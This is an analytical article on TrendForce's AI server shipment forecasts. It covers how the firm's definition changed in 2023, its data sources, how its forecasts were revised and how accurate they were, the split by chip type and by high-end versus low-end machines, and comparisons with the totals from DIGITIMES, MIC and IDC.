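# TrendForce AI server shipment forecasts as a gauge of global compute growth

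## What does TrendForce count as an AI server, and how does it arrive at the number?

TrendForce is a market research firm in Taipei that estimates how many AI servers manufacturers ship worldwide each quarter and each year. People often use its totals, such as about 1.2 million AI servers for 2023, to gauge how fast the world's AI computing power is growing. Kevin Lin founded the firm in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a platform for memory chip market research. In 2015 it bought a second research firm, the Topology Research Institute (TrendForce, 2020). TrendForce now has more than 200 staff, covers display panels, LEDs and solar power as well as semiconductors, and sells most of its detailed research by subscription.

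### Servers, accelerators and shipments

A server is a computer that many people or programs share over a network. *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach 366 billion in 2025* (2025), from the American research firm IDC, lists its usual parts as one or more processors, a motherboard, memory, storage, power supplies and network connections. An AI server also has accelerators, which are chips that do the heavy arithmetic AI requires. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are general-purpose accelerators, and Nvidia and AMD dominate the market for them. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of work, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Companies use accelerators for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the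 finished model.

Shipments are the units that manufacturers deliver in a given period, not the installed stock. A server that left the factory in 2023 and still runs in 2026 counts only toward 2023 shipments.

Nobody has a meter on the world's AI computing capacity, the total arithmetic that all its accelerators can do per second. Anyone who wants to know it has to build it up from parts, and for the machines shipped in one year the sum looks like this:

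capacity shipped = servers × accelerators per server × arithmetic per second per accelerator

TrendForce's headline figure supplies the first term only. People reach for it anyway, for understandable reasons. It is free, it comes out several times a year, and it covers every maker at once. It is also a count of machines, whereas revenue mixes quantity with price, and price matters a great deal here. According to TrendForce's *AI Servers* (2023), an article on the firm's news site that carries a "sponsored content" label, an AI server cost 15 to 20 times as much as the servers that cloud providers traditionally bought. (Cloud providers are companies that run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or ByteDance.)

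### The definition changed in spring 2023

TrendForce has used the term "AI server" for at least two quite different sets of machines. In March 2023, *Shipments of AI Servers Will Climb at CAGR of 10.8%* used it for servers with general-purpose GPUs, which made up almost 1% of all servers shipped in 2022. By the end of May, *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* was using it for servers with GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs, and forecast shipments of about 1.2 million in 2023, nearly 9% of all servers. In April, *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023* (Liu and Ju, 2023) had described Nvidia's AI servers as machines with four or eight high-end graphics cards on average.

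| Release | What TrendForce counted | Size | Expected growth in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Servers with general-purpose GPUs | Almost 1% of all servers in 2022 | 8% |
| April 2023 | AI servers, which the text discusses as servers with high-end general-purpose GPUs | No figure | 15.4% |
| May 2023 | Servers with GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs | About 1.2 million, nearly 9% of all servers in 2023 | 38.4% |

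Most of the one-year jump in AI servers' reported share of the market, from 1% to 9%, cannot be growth. Simple arithmetic on TrendForce's own numbers shows this.

In a 2023 release that the hardware site TechPowerUp reposted, TrendForce forecast shipments of 13.835 million servers of all kinds that year, down 2.85%. That implies about 14.2 million in 2022 (derived), so "almost 1%" is at most about 142,000 machines. *See Generative AI's Impact on the AI Server Market to 2025*, a slide deck by a senior TrendForce analyst (Kung, 2024), uses the newer definition and lists 877,000 AI servers for 2022, or about 6% of all servers (derived). Because both figures are for 2022, growth in demand can't explain the roughly sixfold difference. It comes from the change in what TrendForce counted, though better data may account for some of it, since TrendForce has not published a reconciliation of the two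 series. During 2023, AI server growth and a shrinking market for ordinary servers raised the share from about 6% to nearly 9%, a factor of about 1.4 (derived).

The March count probably covered servers with high-end GPUs and little else. "Servers with GPUs" would be too broad a definition, because servers with Nvidia chips alone made up 60–70% of the May total, several times more than the March figure allows. Counting only servers with Nvidia's high-end chips fits much better. Kung's breakdown puts these at 18.4% of the 2023 total, or about 217,000 (derived). TrendForce expected shipments of servers with Nvidia's two flagship chips, the A100 and H100, to grow 50% that year, which implies about 145,000 in 2022, or 1% of all servers (derived). The March figure for Microsoft also supports the narrower definition. About 25,000 AI servers in 2023 would be some 16% of the March total but only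 2% of the May total (derived), and the higher share is more consistent with the March release's estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together bought two-thirds of the world's AI servers in 2022.

The May release described TrendForce's new forecast of 29% compound annual growth for 2022 to 2026 as an upward revision, and did not mention any change of definition. (Compound annual growth is the constant yearly rate that would lead from the first figure to the last.) The March forecast for the same years was 10.8%. The two forecasts cover different sets of machines, so the difference between them does not measure how much ChatGPT changed the firm's expectations.

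### How wide the newer definition is

Kung's newer definition, given in a note to one slide, is that AI servers are designed for AI training and inference and carry "acceleration chips such as GPU, FPGA, and ASIC". Another slide lists the chips, with Nvidia's H100 and its successors, AMD's MI300 and Google's TPUs at the top. Nvidia's L40S, which is suited to both training and inference, is in the middle. The lower part of the list includes the L4 and L2, small inference cards that use ordinary graphics memory, and FPGAs such as AMD's Virtex, which uses a much older manufacturing process (16 nanometres, against 4 for the H100).

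Each server counts as one, whatever chips it contains, so a machine with eight H100s adds as much to the total as a machine with L4s. TrendForce sorts AI servers into two classes, "AI Training (High-end)" and "AI Inference (low-end)". By Kung's figures, the low-end class made up more than two-thirds of the 2023 count (derived), but the free releases rarely give that split. The definition doesn't include a minimum number of chips. The closest thing to one is in the sponsored article of June 2023, which defines an AI server in the "narrow" sense as a server with at least one GPU and in the "broad" sense as a server with any AI chip.

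TrendForce still seems to use the broad definition. For 2026, it expected GPUs to account for 69.7% of AI server shipments and ASICs for 27.8% (TrendForce, 2026). The remaining 2.5% (derived) is presumably FPGAs.

Other firms classify servers differently. IDC treats a server as non-accelerated if the customer bought the accelerator separately and installed it, a case TrendForce's published definition does not address. DIGITIMES, a rival in Taipei, calls an AI server "high-end" only if it has high-bandwidth memory. By that definition, 2.37 million of a little over 2.5 million AI servers in 2026 are high-end, according to Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026).

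### Where the number comes from

TrendForce publishes little about its method. It says that it collects first-hand data by working closely with equipment brands, contract manufacturers and leading suppliers, and that its analysts study production capacity and fabrication technology, then combine this research with secondary sources to build their models. It describes its method for the AI server figures in particular in one sentence. TrendForce's *3Q24 AI Server Datasheet* (2024) says that the firm combines its expertise in chip foundries and servers with "the supply chain" to estimate shipments accurately, and the same sentence appears on several other product pages.

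The tables of contents of its paid reports are more informative. They point to four places where an analyst can take a reading.

TrendForce's most direct source is the contract manufacturers, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which build servers for other companies. It follows their plans closely. The April issue of TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) has a section on the latest revisions to each manufacturer's growth rate for the year. The issue from the previous October, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2025), tracks the growth of "L6 MB" production, which means output at the motherboard stage, before the server is finished. Server brands are a second source. According to TrendForce's *AI/HBM/Server Research Reports*, the firm noted in February 2023 that Dell, HPE, Inspur and Sugon had all lowered their shipment plans.

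These readings overlap. TrendForce's *Development of AI Servers and GPGPU Will Flourish* (2023) distinguishes AI servers that go straight from the contract manufacturer to a cloud provider from those sold through a brand such as Dell. If a contract manufacturer builds a server for Dell, both companies may report it, and the analyst has to remove one of the two reports. TrendForce does not publish how it does this.

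TrendForce also draws on buyers' orders and capital spending. In August 2026, it raised its forecast for the year's growth in shipments from 28% to nearly 31%, as Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports. It cited stronger orders for Nvidia's rack-scale systems (cabinets of linked accelerators sold as one machine), new ASICs at Google and Amazon, and faster deployment of domestic chips in China. It also expected the capital spending of nine large cloud providers to rise by about 90%, to more than $886.7 billion, which is about three times as fast as shipments. Some of the money goes into buildings, cooling and power, and some into more expensive machines, so estimating shipments from spending requires several assumptions, which TrendForce does not publish.

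The fourth reading comes from the supply of two components that most high-end accelerators need. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it faster. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, in five stacks. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. The leading version, CoWoS from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, mounts the parts side by side on a layer of silicon that wires them together. Both components were scarce in early 2024. TechPowerUp's *HBM3 Initially Exclusively Supplied by SK Hynix*, a repost of a TrendForce release, puts the time from starting an HBM wafer to the final product at more than two quarters. When these components are scarce, their supply is useful to a forecaster because it caps the number of high-end chips that can be made some months later.

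Server estimates are easy to check against chip shipments. Kung expected Nvidia to ship about 3.5 million high-end GPUs in 2024, and his share figures imply about 523,000 servers, or 6.7 GPUs per server (derived). Servers usually hold four or eight GPUs, so the two estimates are at least consistent. TrendForce is well placed to make this check because memory is its oldest business and it sells a separate HBM service that breaks down consumption by AI chip.

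The check doesn't cover low-end servers, though. Cards like the L4 use neither HBM nor CoWoS, and servers with such cards made up a large part of the 2023 count. For these servers, TrendForce has to rely on what manufacturers and buyers tell it.

### What it sells, and what it leaves out

The press releases are free and usually contain a growth rate, a few shares and some commentary. The August 2026 release, for example, gave growth for the year but not the number of servers. The releases draw on a paid service, the AI Server Package, which a reseller lists in TrendForce's *DRAMeXchange Market Intelligence Service* at $40,000 a year for five users. According to TrendForce's *Membership Plans*, subscribers get a server market bulletin every two weeks, plus a written report and a datasheet every quarter.

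Most of the detail is in the datasheet. The contents page of TrendForce's *2025年第四季AI伺服器產業數據* (2025), the edition for the last quarter of 2025, lists chips by supplier, servers by chip, the AI share of all servers, CoWoS by supplier and memory use. The bulletins also contain data, and TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) for June includes quarterly shipments of AI servers and of all servers from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Kung's slides are useful to outsiders because they show much of what subscribers pay for, as of August 2024.

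TrendForce's methodology page gives no sample size, no error range and no audit of past forecasts. It does not say how many manufacturers supply data, how the analysts settle conflicts between sources, or at which handover a server counts as shipped. It also does not explain how TrendForce counts rack-scale systems, which can hold dozens of accelerators.

Corrections are hard to trace as well. When TrendForce first sent out its May 2023 release over Business Wire, it forecast that AI server shipments would grow 22% a year from 2022 to 2026. The copy on the firm's own site now has 29%, with no visible note of the change. The difference amounts to nearly half a million servers in 2026 (derived). The higher figure is probably the intended one, because at 22% growth, AI servers could reach the 15% market share the release also forecast for 2026 only if total server shipments shrank.

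TrendForce's count of all servers, the denominator for the AI share, has a similar problem. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-4Q24* (2024) put total shipments in 2024 at 13.7 million. Three months later, the summary of TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-1Q25* (2025) gave 14.6 million for the same year. The higher figure could be a revision, or a 2025 figure mislabeled as 2024. Using it with Kung's forecast of 1.67 million AI servers for 2024 lowers the AI share from 12.2% to 11.4% (derived).

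TrendForce has a commercial incentive to forecast growth, because it gains from press attention and sells more subscriptions in a booming market. It also relies on manufacturers for data while selling research to large companies, and it does not say how far the two groups overlap. However, subscribers that build servers can check the datasheet against their own shipments, which gives TrendForce a reason to be accurate, although the public doesn't see those checks. Its 2023 forecasts for all servers also do not look like salesmanship. By February, TrendForce had cut its growth forecast for the year more than once, to 1.31%, and by spring it expected a decline of 2.85%. By October, the expected total was down to 13.4 million servers, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-3Q23* (2023).

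## How have the forecasts changed since 2023, and how well have they held up?

In May 2023, TrendForce expected manufacturers to ship 2.37 million AI servers in 2026. Its more recent growth rates put the 2026 figure at about 2.8 million (derived), so the early forecast was about 15% too low. The table lists the main public forecasts in order. Releases from January 2025 on give growth rates but no unit counts, so I calculated the derived figures by applying the rates in sequence to TrendForce's 2023 figure of 1.18 million servers.

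| Published | Year forecast | AI servers shipped | Growth | Share of all servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (older, narrower definition) | 2023 | – | 8%, then 10.8% a year for 2022–2026 | Almost 1% in 2022 |
| May 2023 | 2023 | 1.18 million | 38.4% | Nearly 9% |
| May 2023 | 2026 | 2.37 million | 29% a year from 2022 | 15% |
| December 2023 | 2023 | 1.18 million | 34.5% | – |
| December 2023 | 2024 | 1.65 million (derived) | About 40.2% | Over 12% |
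| July 2024 | 2024 | 1.67 million | 41.5% | 12.2% |
| August 2024 | 2025 | 2.131 million | 27.6% | 14.8% |
| August 2024 | 2026 | 2.497 million | 17.2% | – |
| August 2024 | 2027 | 2.917 million | 16.8% | About 19% |
| January 2025 | 2024 | 1.72 million (derived) | 46% | – |
| January 2025 | 2025 | 2.2 million (derived) | Nearly 28% | More than 15% |
| July 2025 | 2025 | 2.14 million (derived) | 24.3% | – |
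| October 2025 | 2025 | 2.14 million (derived) | About 24% | – |
| October 2025 | 2026 | Over 2.56 million (derived) | More than 20% | 17% |
| January 2026 | 2026 | Over 2.73 million (derived) | More than 28% | – |
| April 2026 | 2026 | 2.73 million (derived) | About 28% | – |
| August 2026 | 2026 | 2.8 million (derived) | Nearly 31% | – |

### Two misleading numbers from 2023

The March 2023 forecast covers a different set of machines from the later ones, so a fair comparison starts in May. Even in that comparison, two of the published rates can be misleading.

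The first is the growth rate for 2023, which fell from 38.4% in May to 34.5% in December because TrendForce raised its shipment figure for 2022 and left the one for 2023 unchanged. Clarke's *AI server shipments to leap up 40% in 2023* reported that the May forecast was based on 855,000 AI servers in 2022 and 1.18 million in 2023. At the end of the year, TrendForce's *Changes in the Landscape of the AI Chip Market* (2023) still had 1.18 million for 2023. Kung's slides put 2022 at 877,000, and 1.18 million is 34.5% more than that.

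The other is the growth rate for 2022 to 2026, which is 22% a year in the Business Wire copy of TrendForce's May release and 29% on the firm's own site. Clarke's figures show that 29% is correct. Shipments were 855,000 in 2022 and the forecast for 2026 was 2.37 million, and (2,370,000 / 855,000)^(1/4) − 1 is 29%. Growth of 22% a year would have led to only 1.89 million (derived).

### Why the forecasts moved

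In 2023, TrendForce attributed growth in AI server demand mainly to chatbots. In March, it expected them to lift demand but also noted that companies were cutting IT budgets because of inflation and slow economic growth. By May, it saw a noticeable rise in demand for cloud servers with four to eight GPUs, and for servers with two to four GPUs at the "edge", close to users instead of in a central data centre.

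Supply also mattered in 2024. According to TrendForce's *Global AI Server Demand Surge Expected to Drive 2024 Market Value* (2024), the wait for an H100 fell from 40–50 weeks to less than 16 because TSMC and the memory makers had expanded production. The same release raised the forecast for the year to 1.67 million servers. Six months later, TrendForce's *AI Server Market Will Keep Growing Through 2025* (2025) put 2024 growth higher still, at 46%. It attributed this to demand from server brands and from US and Chinese cloud providers for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100.

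TrendForce's forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2025 fell from nearly 28% at the start of the year to 24.3% by July, which its *Geopolitical Tensions and US Export Restrictions Slightly Temper AI Server Shipment Growth* (2025) attributes to US export restrictions and political tension over China. The main worry was the H20, a Hopper chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. TrendForce had warned in a June bulletin that an export ban could disrupt H20 shipments. The US then relented, and by August TrendForce expected Hopper chips to make up a larger share of shipments as a result.

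That did not restore the forecast. In October, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) put growth for the year at about 24%. It again cited the H20 restrictions, as well as minor delays to GB300 and B300 systems. Those systems use a late version of Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper.

TrendForce's cuts to its 2025 growth forecast barely changed the expected number of servers, because the 2024 base had risen in the meantime. In August 2024, TrendForce forecast 27.6% growth on a base of 1.67 million servers, or 2.131 million in 2025. The later forecast of 24% growth on 1.72 million comes to 2.14 million (derived).

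TrendForce has only raised its forecast for 2026 shipment growth, from "more than 20%" in October 2025 to more than 28% three months later in *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026). This may be the largest upward revision since 2023, and it has the weakest explanation. In January, TrendForce cited spending by North American cloud providers, government-backed "sovereign" clouds, in-house ASICs and growing use of inference, much the same causes it had named in October. Since "more than 20%" is only a lower bound, part of the apparent revision could be rounding.

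The August increase reflects extra orders for Nvidia's rack-scale systems from second-tier data centre operators as well as the largest cloud providers, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

August's figure appears to be the latest that TrendForce has released for free, though subscribers have since received a new datasheet, dated 1 October, and several bulletins. A more recent TrendForce forecast has the same growth rate but covers server CPUs. According to TMTPost's *机构：预估服务器CPU今年出货增幅31%，2027年出货量有望增逾40%* (2026), the firm said on 22 October that CPU shipments for servers would grow 31% in 2026 and more than 40% in 2027. CPUs are general-purpose processors that ordinary servers also have, so the 40% is not a forecast for AI servers.

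### The share of all servers

AI servers' share of the market depends on two things, and only one of them is AI. Kung's quarterly figures show both:

| Quarter | AI servers | All servers | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q 2023 | 317,000 | 3,550,000 | 8.9% |
| 4Q 2023 | 360,000 | 3,520,000 | 10.2% |
| 1Q 2024 | 340,000 | 3,154,000 | 10.8% |
| 2Q 2024 | 407,000 | 3,415,000 | 11.9% |
| 3Q 2024 (forecast) | 455,000 | 3,564,000 | 12.8% |
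| 4Q 2024 (forecast) | 468,000 | 3,499,000 | 13.4% |

In the first quarter of 2024, AI server shipments fell by 5.6%, but their share of all server shipments rose because the total fell by 10.4%. Over the whole period, AI server shipments grew by 48% while shipments of all other servers fell by about 6% (derived).

TrendForce's July 2024 release obscures this decline by giving 1.9% as the 2024 growth of "general" servers, meaning those without AI accelerators. Kung's slides, a month later, give the same 1.9% as the growth of all servers. The slides must be right, because only that reading fits the other numbers. AI servers made up 8.8% of the market in 2023, which puts that year's total at about 13.4 million. Growth of 1.9% in the total gives 13.6 million in 2024 and an AI share of 12.2%, as published. If the 1.9% applied only to general servers, the AI share would have been about 11.8%.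 General server shipments therefore fell by about 2% in 2024, although the release implies they grew slowly. The totals, the 11.8% share and the 2% fall are derived. TrendForce attributed the weakness in general servers to cloud providers putting their budgets into AI servers.

The market for ordinary servers then began to recover. TrendForce's *AI Server / Data Center* lists a February 2025 report that raised the forecast for growth in all servers that year to nearly 7%, and mentions data centre expansion prompted by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. By July the estimate was about 5%. The higher of TrendForce's two totals for 2024 is probably the February forecast for 2025 with the wrong year on it, since growth of nearly 7% on 13.7 million gives roughly 14.6 million (derived).

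In 2026 the recovery became much stronger. TrendForce gave two reasons in January. Cloud providers were replacing servers they had bought in the boom of 2019–2021, and inference needs ordinary servers too, for storage and for the work before and after the AI model runs. But suppliers could not keep up, and the forecast for all servers has swung widely:

- 9.3% growth in late 2025, in TrendForce's *4Q25 Server Market Report*
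- 12.8% in January 2026
- close to 20% at some point before mid-April
- about 13% in April, in TrendForce's *Server Growth Slows on Component Delays; 2026 Shipments to Rise 13% YoY* (2026)
- upgrades in TrendForce's bulletin of 21 May and TrendForce's bulletin of 4 June

The April cut came from parts shortages. Buyers were waiting nearly a year for some circuit boards and CPUs, and the wait for power management chips was growing from 21–26 weeks to 35–40. Suppliers were filling AI server makers' orders first because they were worth more. AI servers' share therefore rises both because more of them ship and because they take parts that ordinary servers need.

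The AI share of server shipments is a poor measure of how fast AI hardware is growing, because it also depends on how many ordinary servers ship. As a rough calculation, if total shipments were 13.7 million in 2024 and grew by 5% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, ordinary servers would grow by about 10% in 2026, and 2.8 million AI servers would make up about 17% of the total. With no growth in ordinary servers that year, the same 2.8 million would be nearly 19%. If total shipments grew by 20%, as TrendForce expected for a while, they would be about 16% (all derived).

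### The track record

TrendForce's forecasts for the year ahead have been fairly accurate, judged against its own later estimates. In December 2023, it expected shipments of about 1.65 million AI servers in 2024, 4% fewer than it later estimated. Its January 2025 forecast for that year was about 3% too high. Its January 2026 forecast is about 2% below its August one (all derived).

TrendForce's turn-of-the-year forecasts were also more accurate than assuming that each year's growth rate would match the previous year's. That assumption would have missed the growth rate by about 12 percentage points in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 7 in 2026, while the forecasts missed by about 6, 4 and 3 (derived).

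TrendForce's longer forecasts were less accurate, and both were too low. Kung's slides show shipments of 2.497 million for 2026, which is 11% below the current estimate, while the May 2023 forecast was 15% below it. The error in the growth rate is more serious for anyone using the series to gauge growth. In August 2024, TrendForce expected growth to slow to 17.2% in 2026. It now expects nearly 31%, which would bring 2026 shipments close to the 2.917 million it had forecast for 2027. The May 2023 forecast was for growth of 29% a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with about 34% on current figures (derived).

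These comparisons check TrendForce's forecasts only against its own later estimates, which come from the same analysts and presumably the same contacts. Nobody has published a census of AI servers to test them against. If the firm consistently missed some kinds of server, its forecasts and later estimates would both leave them out and would still agree. The lack of an independent count also makes it hard to tell why TrendForce's figure for 2023 was 1.18 million in May of that year, in December, and again in August 2024. The firm may have forecast the year almost perfectly, which is possible when shortages limit what manufacturers can build, or it may not have revisited the number.

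The total of 2.8 million for 2026 is also uncertain because TrendForce may have revised its figures for earlier years since it stopped giving unit counts. A revision as large as the one for 2022 would shift the total by about 70,000 (derived). In its bulletin of 9 April 2026, TrendForce expected full-year shipments "exceeding two million units", which is consistent with 2.7 or 2.8 million if read as a lower bound. The phrase appears under the heading "AI Server Outlook", so it refers to AI servers rather than all servers, of which manufacturers ship more than three million in a single quarter. It can't mean only slightly more than two million unless TrendForce has greatly reduced its earlier estimates. With 28% growth, 2.1 million servers in 2026 would imply about 1.64 million in 2025, fewer than the firm's figures give for 2024 (derived).

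Outside estimates roughly match TrendForce's total. The DIGITIMES forecast for 2026 is about 10% below what TrendForce's growth rates imply (derived). However, DIGITIMES forecasts much faster growth for its high-end class, at 56%, as Newtalk reports. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts growth of about 12% in 2026 for servers of all kinds, close to TrendForce's April forecast of 13%.

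The year isn't over, and the August forecast could still turn out too high. It relied partly on orders for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reported in November that Vera Rubin was facing supply constraints. The effect on the year's total is probably small, since TrendForce had expected the older GB300 to make up most GPU system shipments and Vera Rubin shipments to increase only gradually in the second half.

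IDC's figures for GPU servers are harder to reconcile with TrendForce's. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), writing for IDC, found that GPU server shipments fell by 10.8% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while their average price rose by 43.6%. TrendForce expects total AI server shipments to grow by nearly 31% in 2026, with GPU servers making up about 70% of them. If GPU server shipments fell by 10.8% over the whole year, TrendForce's forecast would imply that they made up more than 100% of AI server shipments in 2025, which is impossible (derived). One quarter may not represent the whole year, but a gap this wide suggests that the two firms are counting different things. The difference most likely comes from rack-scale systems, which one firm could count as a single server and the other as many.

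## Which chips are in the servers, and why do other firms count more of them?

GPUs are in about 70% of the AI servers that TrendForce counts, and ASICs are in most of the others. These shares have changed little since 2023. In May 2023, TrendForce put Nvidia's GPUs at 60–70% of the market and ASICs at over 20%. For 2024, it put GPU servers at about 71% and ASIC servers at 26%. Its January forecast for 2026 was 69.7% and 27.8%.

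In April, TrendForce lowered its forecast for the ASIC share of 2026 AI server shipments to about 27%, because Meta and Amazon needed time to validate and tune their chips and might ship late. The cut is small, roughly 20,000 servers (derived). A few days earlier, TrendForce had said that Meta's delays were raising demand for GPUs.

Because the total has grown so much, a nearly constant share still means an increase from about 430,000 ASIC servers in 2024 to about 760,000 in 2026 (derived). Google accounts for much of this growth. According to TrendForce's January release, it invests more in its own ASICs than most other cloud providers do and increasingly sells its TPUs to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic. TrendForce expects TPU shipments to keep growing rapidly in 2027, Evertiq reported in August. It also expects Meta, which relies mainly on Nvidia and AMD systems in 2026,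 to deploy its own ASICs much faster in 2027.

### Nvidia's share depends on the denominator

TrendForce has published several market shares for Nvidia that look contradictory, mostly because they are shares of different things.

| Nvidia's share | Year | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 90% | 2024 | Servers with GPUs |
| About 64% | 2024 | All AI servers |
| 49% (derived) | 2024 | All AI chips |
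| About 70% | 2025 | "AI chip market", with no further definition |

The first two agree, since 90% of the 71% of servers that have GPUs is 64%. TrendForce's release describes the 64% as Nvidia's share when all AI chips used in AI servers are included, which sounds like a share of chips. But Kung's slides from August 2024, which list chips and servers separately, show that it is a share of servers. Nvidia had 63.6% of servers in 2024 but only 49.2% of chips (both derived by adding its high-end and low-end shares).

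The gap comes from Nvidia's low-end servers, which made up 32.3% of all AI servers in 2024 but only 13.2% of the chips, so they must hold few chips each. In contrast, the group that Kung labels "Others (Google, AWS, etc.)", which is essentially the ASICs, had 25.3% of servers and 39.3% of chips (derived). Reading a server share as a chip share therefore overstates Nvidia's position and understates Google's and Amazon's.

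It is unclear what the 70% for 2025 measures. TrendForce called it a share of the AI chip market, but Nvidia's forecast share for that year in the slides was 51% of chips and 66% of servers (derived). The 70% could be a share of revenue, or of high-end products only. In the same release, TrendForce forecast that ASIC shipments would "surpass those of GPUs" in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the 69.7% GPU share it gave three months later. It probably meant that ASIC shipments would grow faster than GPU shipments, since it said so in January.

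AMD's figures are also easy to confuse. TrendForce gave AMD about 8% of GPU servers in 2024, which is less than 6% of all AI servers (derived). In Kung's slides, AMD has 8.2% of all AI servers (derived). The slides group AMD with its FPGA business, Xilinx, so the extra 2.5 percentage points are presumably servers with FPGAs. That roughly fits the overall split, in which about 3% of AI servers remain for FPGAs after GPUs and ASICs.

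### Two thirds of the AI servers of 2023 were low-end

People seldom quote TrendForce's split between high-end and low-end machines, although it is more informative about the hardware than the split by chip type. Kung's slides give this split for each group of suppliers. The figures in the following table are all derived by adding the groups together and multiplying by the total shipments on the same slides.

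| | 2023 | 2024 (estimate) | 2025 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end share of AI servers | 31% | 47% | 56% |
| High-end servers | 369,000 | 785,000 | 1.2 million |
| Low-end servers | 811,000 | 885,000 | 933,000 |
| High-end share of AI chips | 46% | 57% | 61% |

Of the 1.18 million AI servers in the much-quoted total for 2023, only about 369,000 were the kind people usually mean when they talk about training large models. Nvidia's low-end machines alone came to about 557,000.

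The headline growth rate for 2024 was 41.5%, but high-end shipments grew by 113% and low-end shipments by 9% (derived). High-end servers accounted for about 85% of the year's increase. The forecast for 2025 is similar, with growth of 53% for high-end servers, 5% for low-end servers and 27.6% overall. In both years, the large number of slow-growing low-end servers kept total growth well below that of high-end servers, which matter most for computing power.

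A few companies buy most of the high-end machines. Kung (2024), in *High-End AI Server Demand from North America's Top Four CSPs*, expected Microsoft to account for 20.2% of demand that year, Google for 16.6%, Amazon for 16% and Meta for 10.8%. Together they would account for about 500,000 of the 785,000 machines (derived).

TrendForce has not published a formal definition of a high-end server. For GPUs, the distinction seems to depend on the type of memory. According to its October 2025 release, high-end chips rely heavily on HBM, while mid-range ones mostly use ordinary graphics memory. ASICs don't follow this pattern. The slides list HBM for every ASIC they name but class more than half of the ASIC servers of 2024 as low-end. "Low-end" there probably refers to the intended use, inference, and not necessarily to a small or weak machine, since the full label is "AI Inference (low-end)".

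TrendForce's paid reports have more recent versions of the split, but their summaries give only hints about it. *AI Server Industry Analysis-1Q26* has a section on an upward revision of the share of mid-range and low-end chips in 2026, and *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* has one on high-end chips remaining the larger group. The 2Q26 summary also puts liquid cooling at 65% of high-end chips, up from 41% in 2025, and at 53% of all AI chips. If only high-end chips had liquid cooling, they would be 53/65, or 82%, of the total, and any liquid cooling among other chips would make that share smaller (derived). The high-end share in 2026 is therefore between half and about 82%, compared with the 61% that Kung forecast for 2025.

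### Only one rival counts more servers in the same year

Two other Taiwanese research organisations have published much larger totals for 2027. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), dated 30 November, forecasts shipments of 4.65 million AI servers. The Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute (MIC) expects 5.4 million, up 17.8%, according to Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026).

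| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 2.14 million (derived) | 2.8 million (derived) | 2.917 million (August 2024 forecast) |
| DIGITIMES | 1.81 million | Over 2.5 million | 4.65 million |
| MIC | – | 4.6 million (derived) | 5.4 million |

TrendForce's figure for 2027 is more than two years old, so the last column is not a fair comparison. In the other two columns, DIGITIMES's forecasts are lower than TrendForce's, by about 15% for 2025 and about 10% for 2026 (derived). Only MIC clearly counts more, by about 64% in 2026 (derived), so the two firms' differences from TrendForce need separate explanations.

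### DIGITIMES: smaller TPU machines

DIGITIMES expects Google's TPU machines to make up more than 40% of AI servers in 2027 and to outnumber Nvidia's. Its public summary doesn't define a server, but its chip forecasts allow an estimate of how many chips one holds. *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (DIGITIMES, 2026) forecasts that Google will ship 8.009 million chips that year. More than 40% of 4.65 million AI servers is at least 1.86 million, so each TPU server would hold at most 4.3 TPUs on average (derived).

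TrendForce's ASIC servers appear to hold about twice as many chips. Kung expected 3.5 million high-end GPUs from Nvidia in 2024. These were 36.0% of all AI chips, which implies a total of about 9.7 million. ASICs were 39.3% of that total, or 3.8 million chips in about 422,000 servers, which works out to nine per server. The chip totals, server count and chips per server are all derived.

If DIGITIMES assumed nine TPUs per server, its 8 million TPUs would fill only about 890,000 servers, and its total for 2027 would drop from 4.65 million servers to about 3.7 million. That is 31% above TrendForce's figure for 2026, which matches the growth TrendForce expects this year (all derived). The match may be a coincidence, since TrendForce's only free forecast of AI server growth in 2027 is the 16.8% in the August 2024 slides, but the number of TPUs per server could by itself account for a gap of about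 a million servers.

This test is imperfect because the chip and server forecasts came out six weeks apart, the 40% might be a share of high-end servers only, and TrendForce's nine chips per server is an average for all ASICs in 2024, not for TPUs in 2027. But small machines do explain why DIGITIMES forecasts that Nvidia will ship more chips than Google in 2027, 9.096 million against 8.009 million, but in fewer servers.

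Much of the jump from 2026 comes from expected growth in chip shipments, regardless of server size. DIGITIMES forecasts that shipments of Google's chips will rise by 134% and those of all ASICs by 110.9%, with ASICs overtaking GPUs for the first time. Newtalk reported that servers with chips from Broadcom, which supplies Google, would make up 29% of DIGITIMES's high-end total for 2026, and that a group including Amazon, Google and MediaTek would add nearly 9%. These shares imply at most about 900,000 TPU servers in 2026, and DIGITIMES expects at least twice as many a year later (derived). It also warns of obstacles such as a shortage of chip substrates and a large stock of unfinished equipment at North American data centres that lack power.

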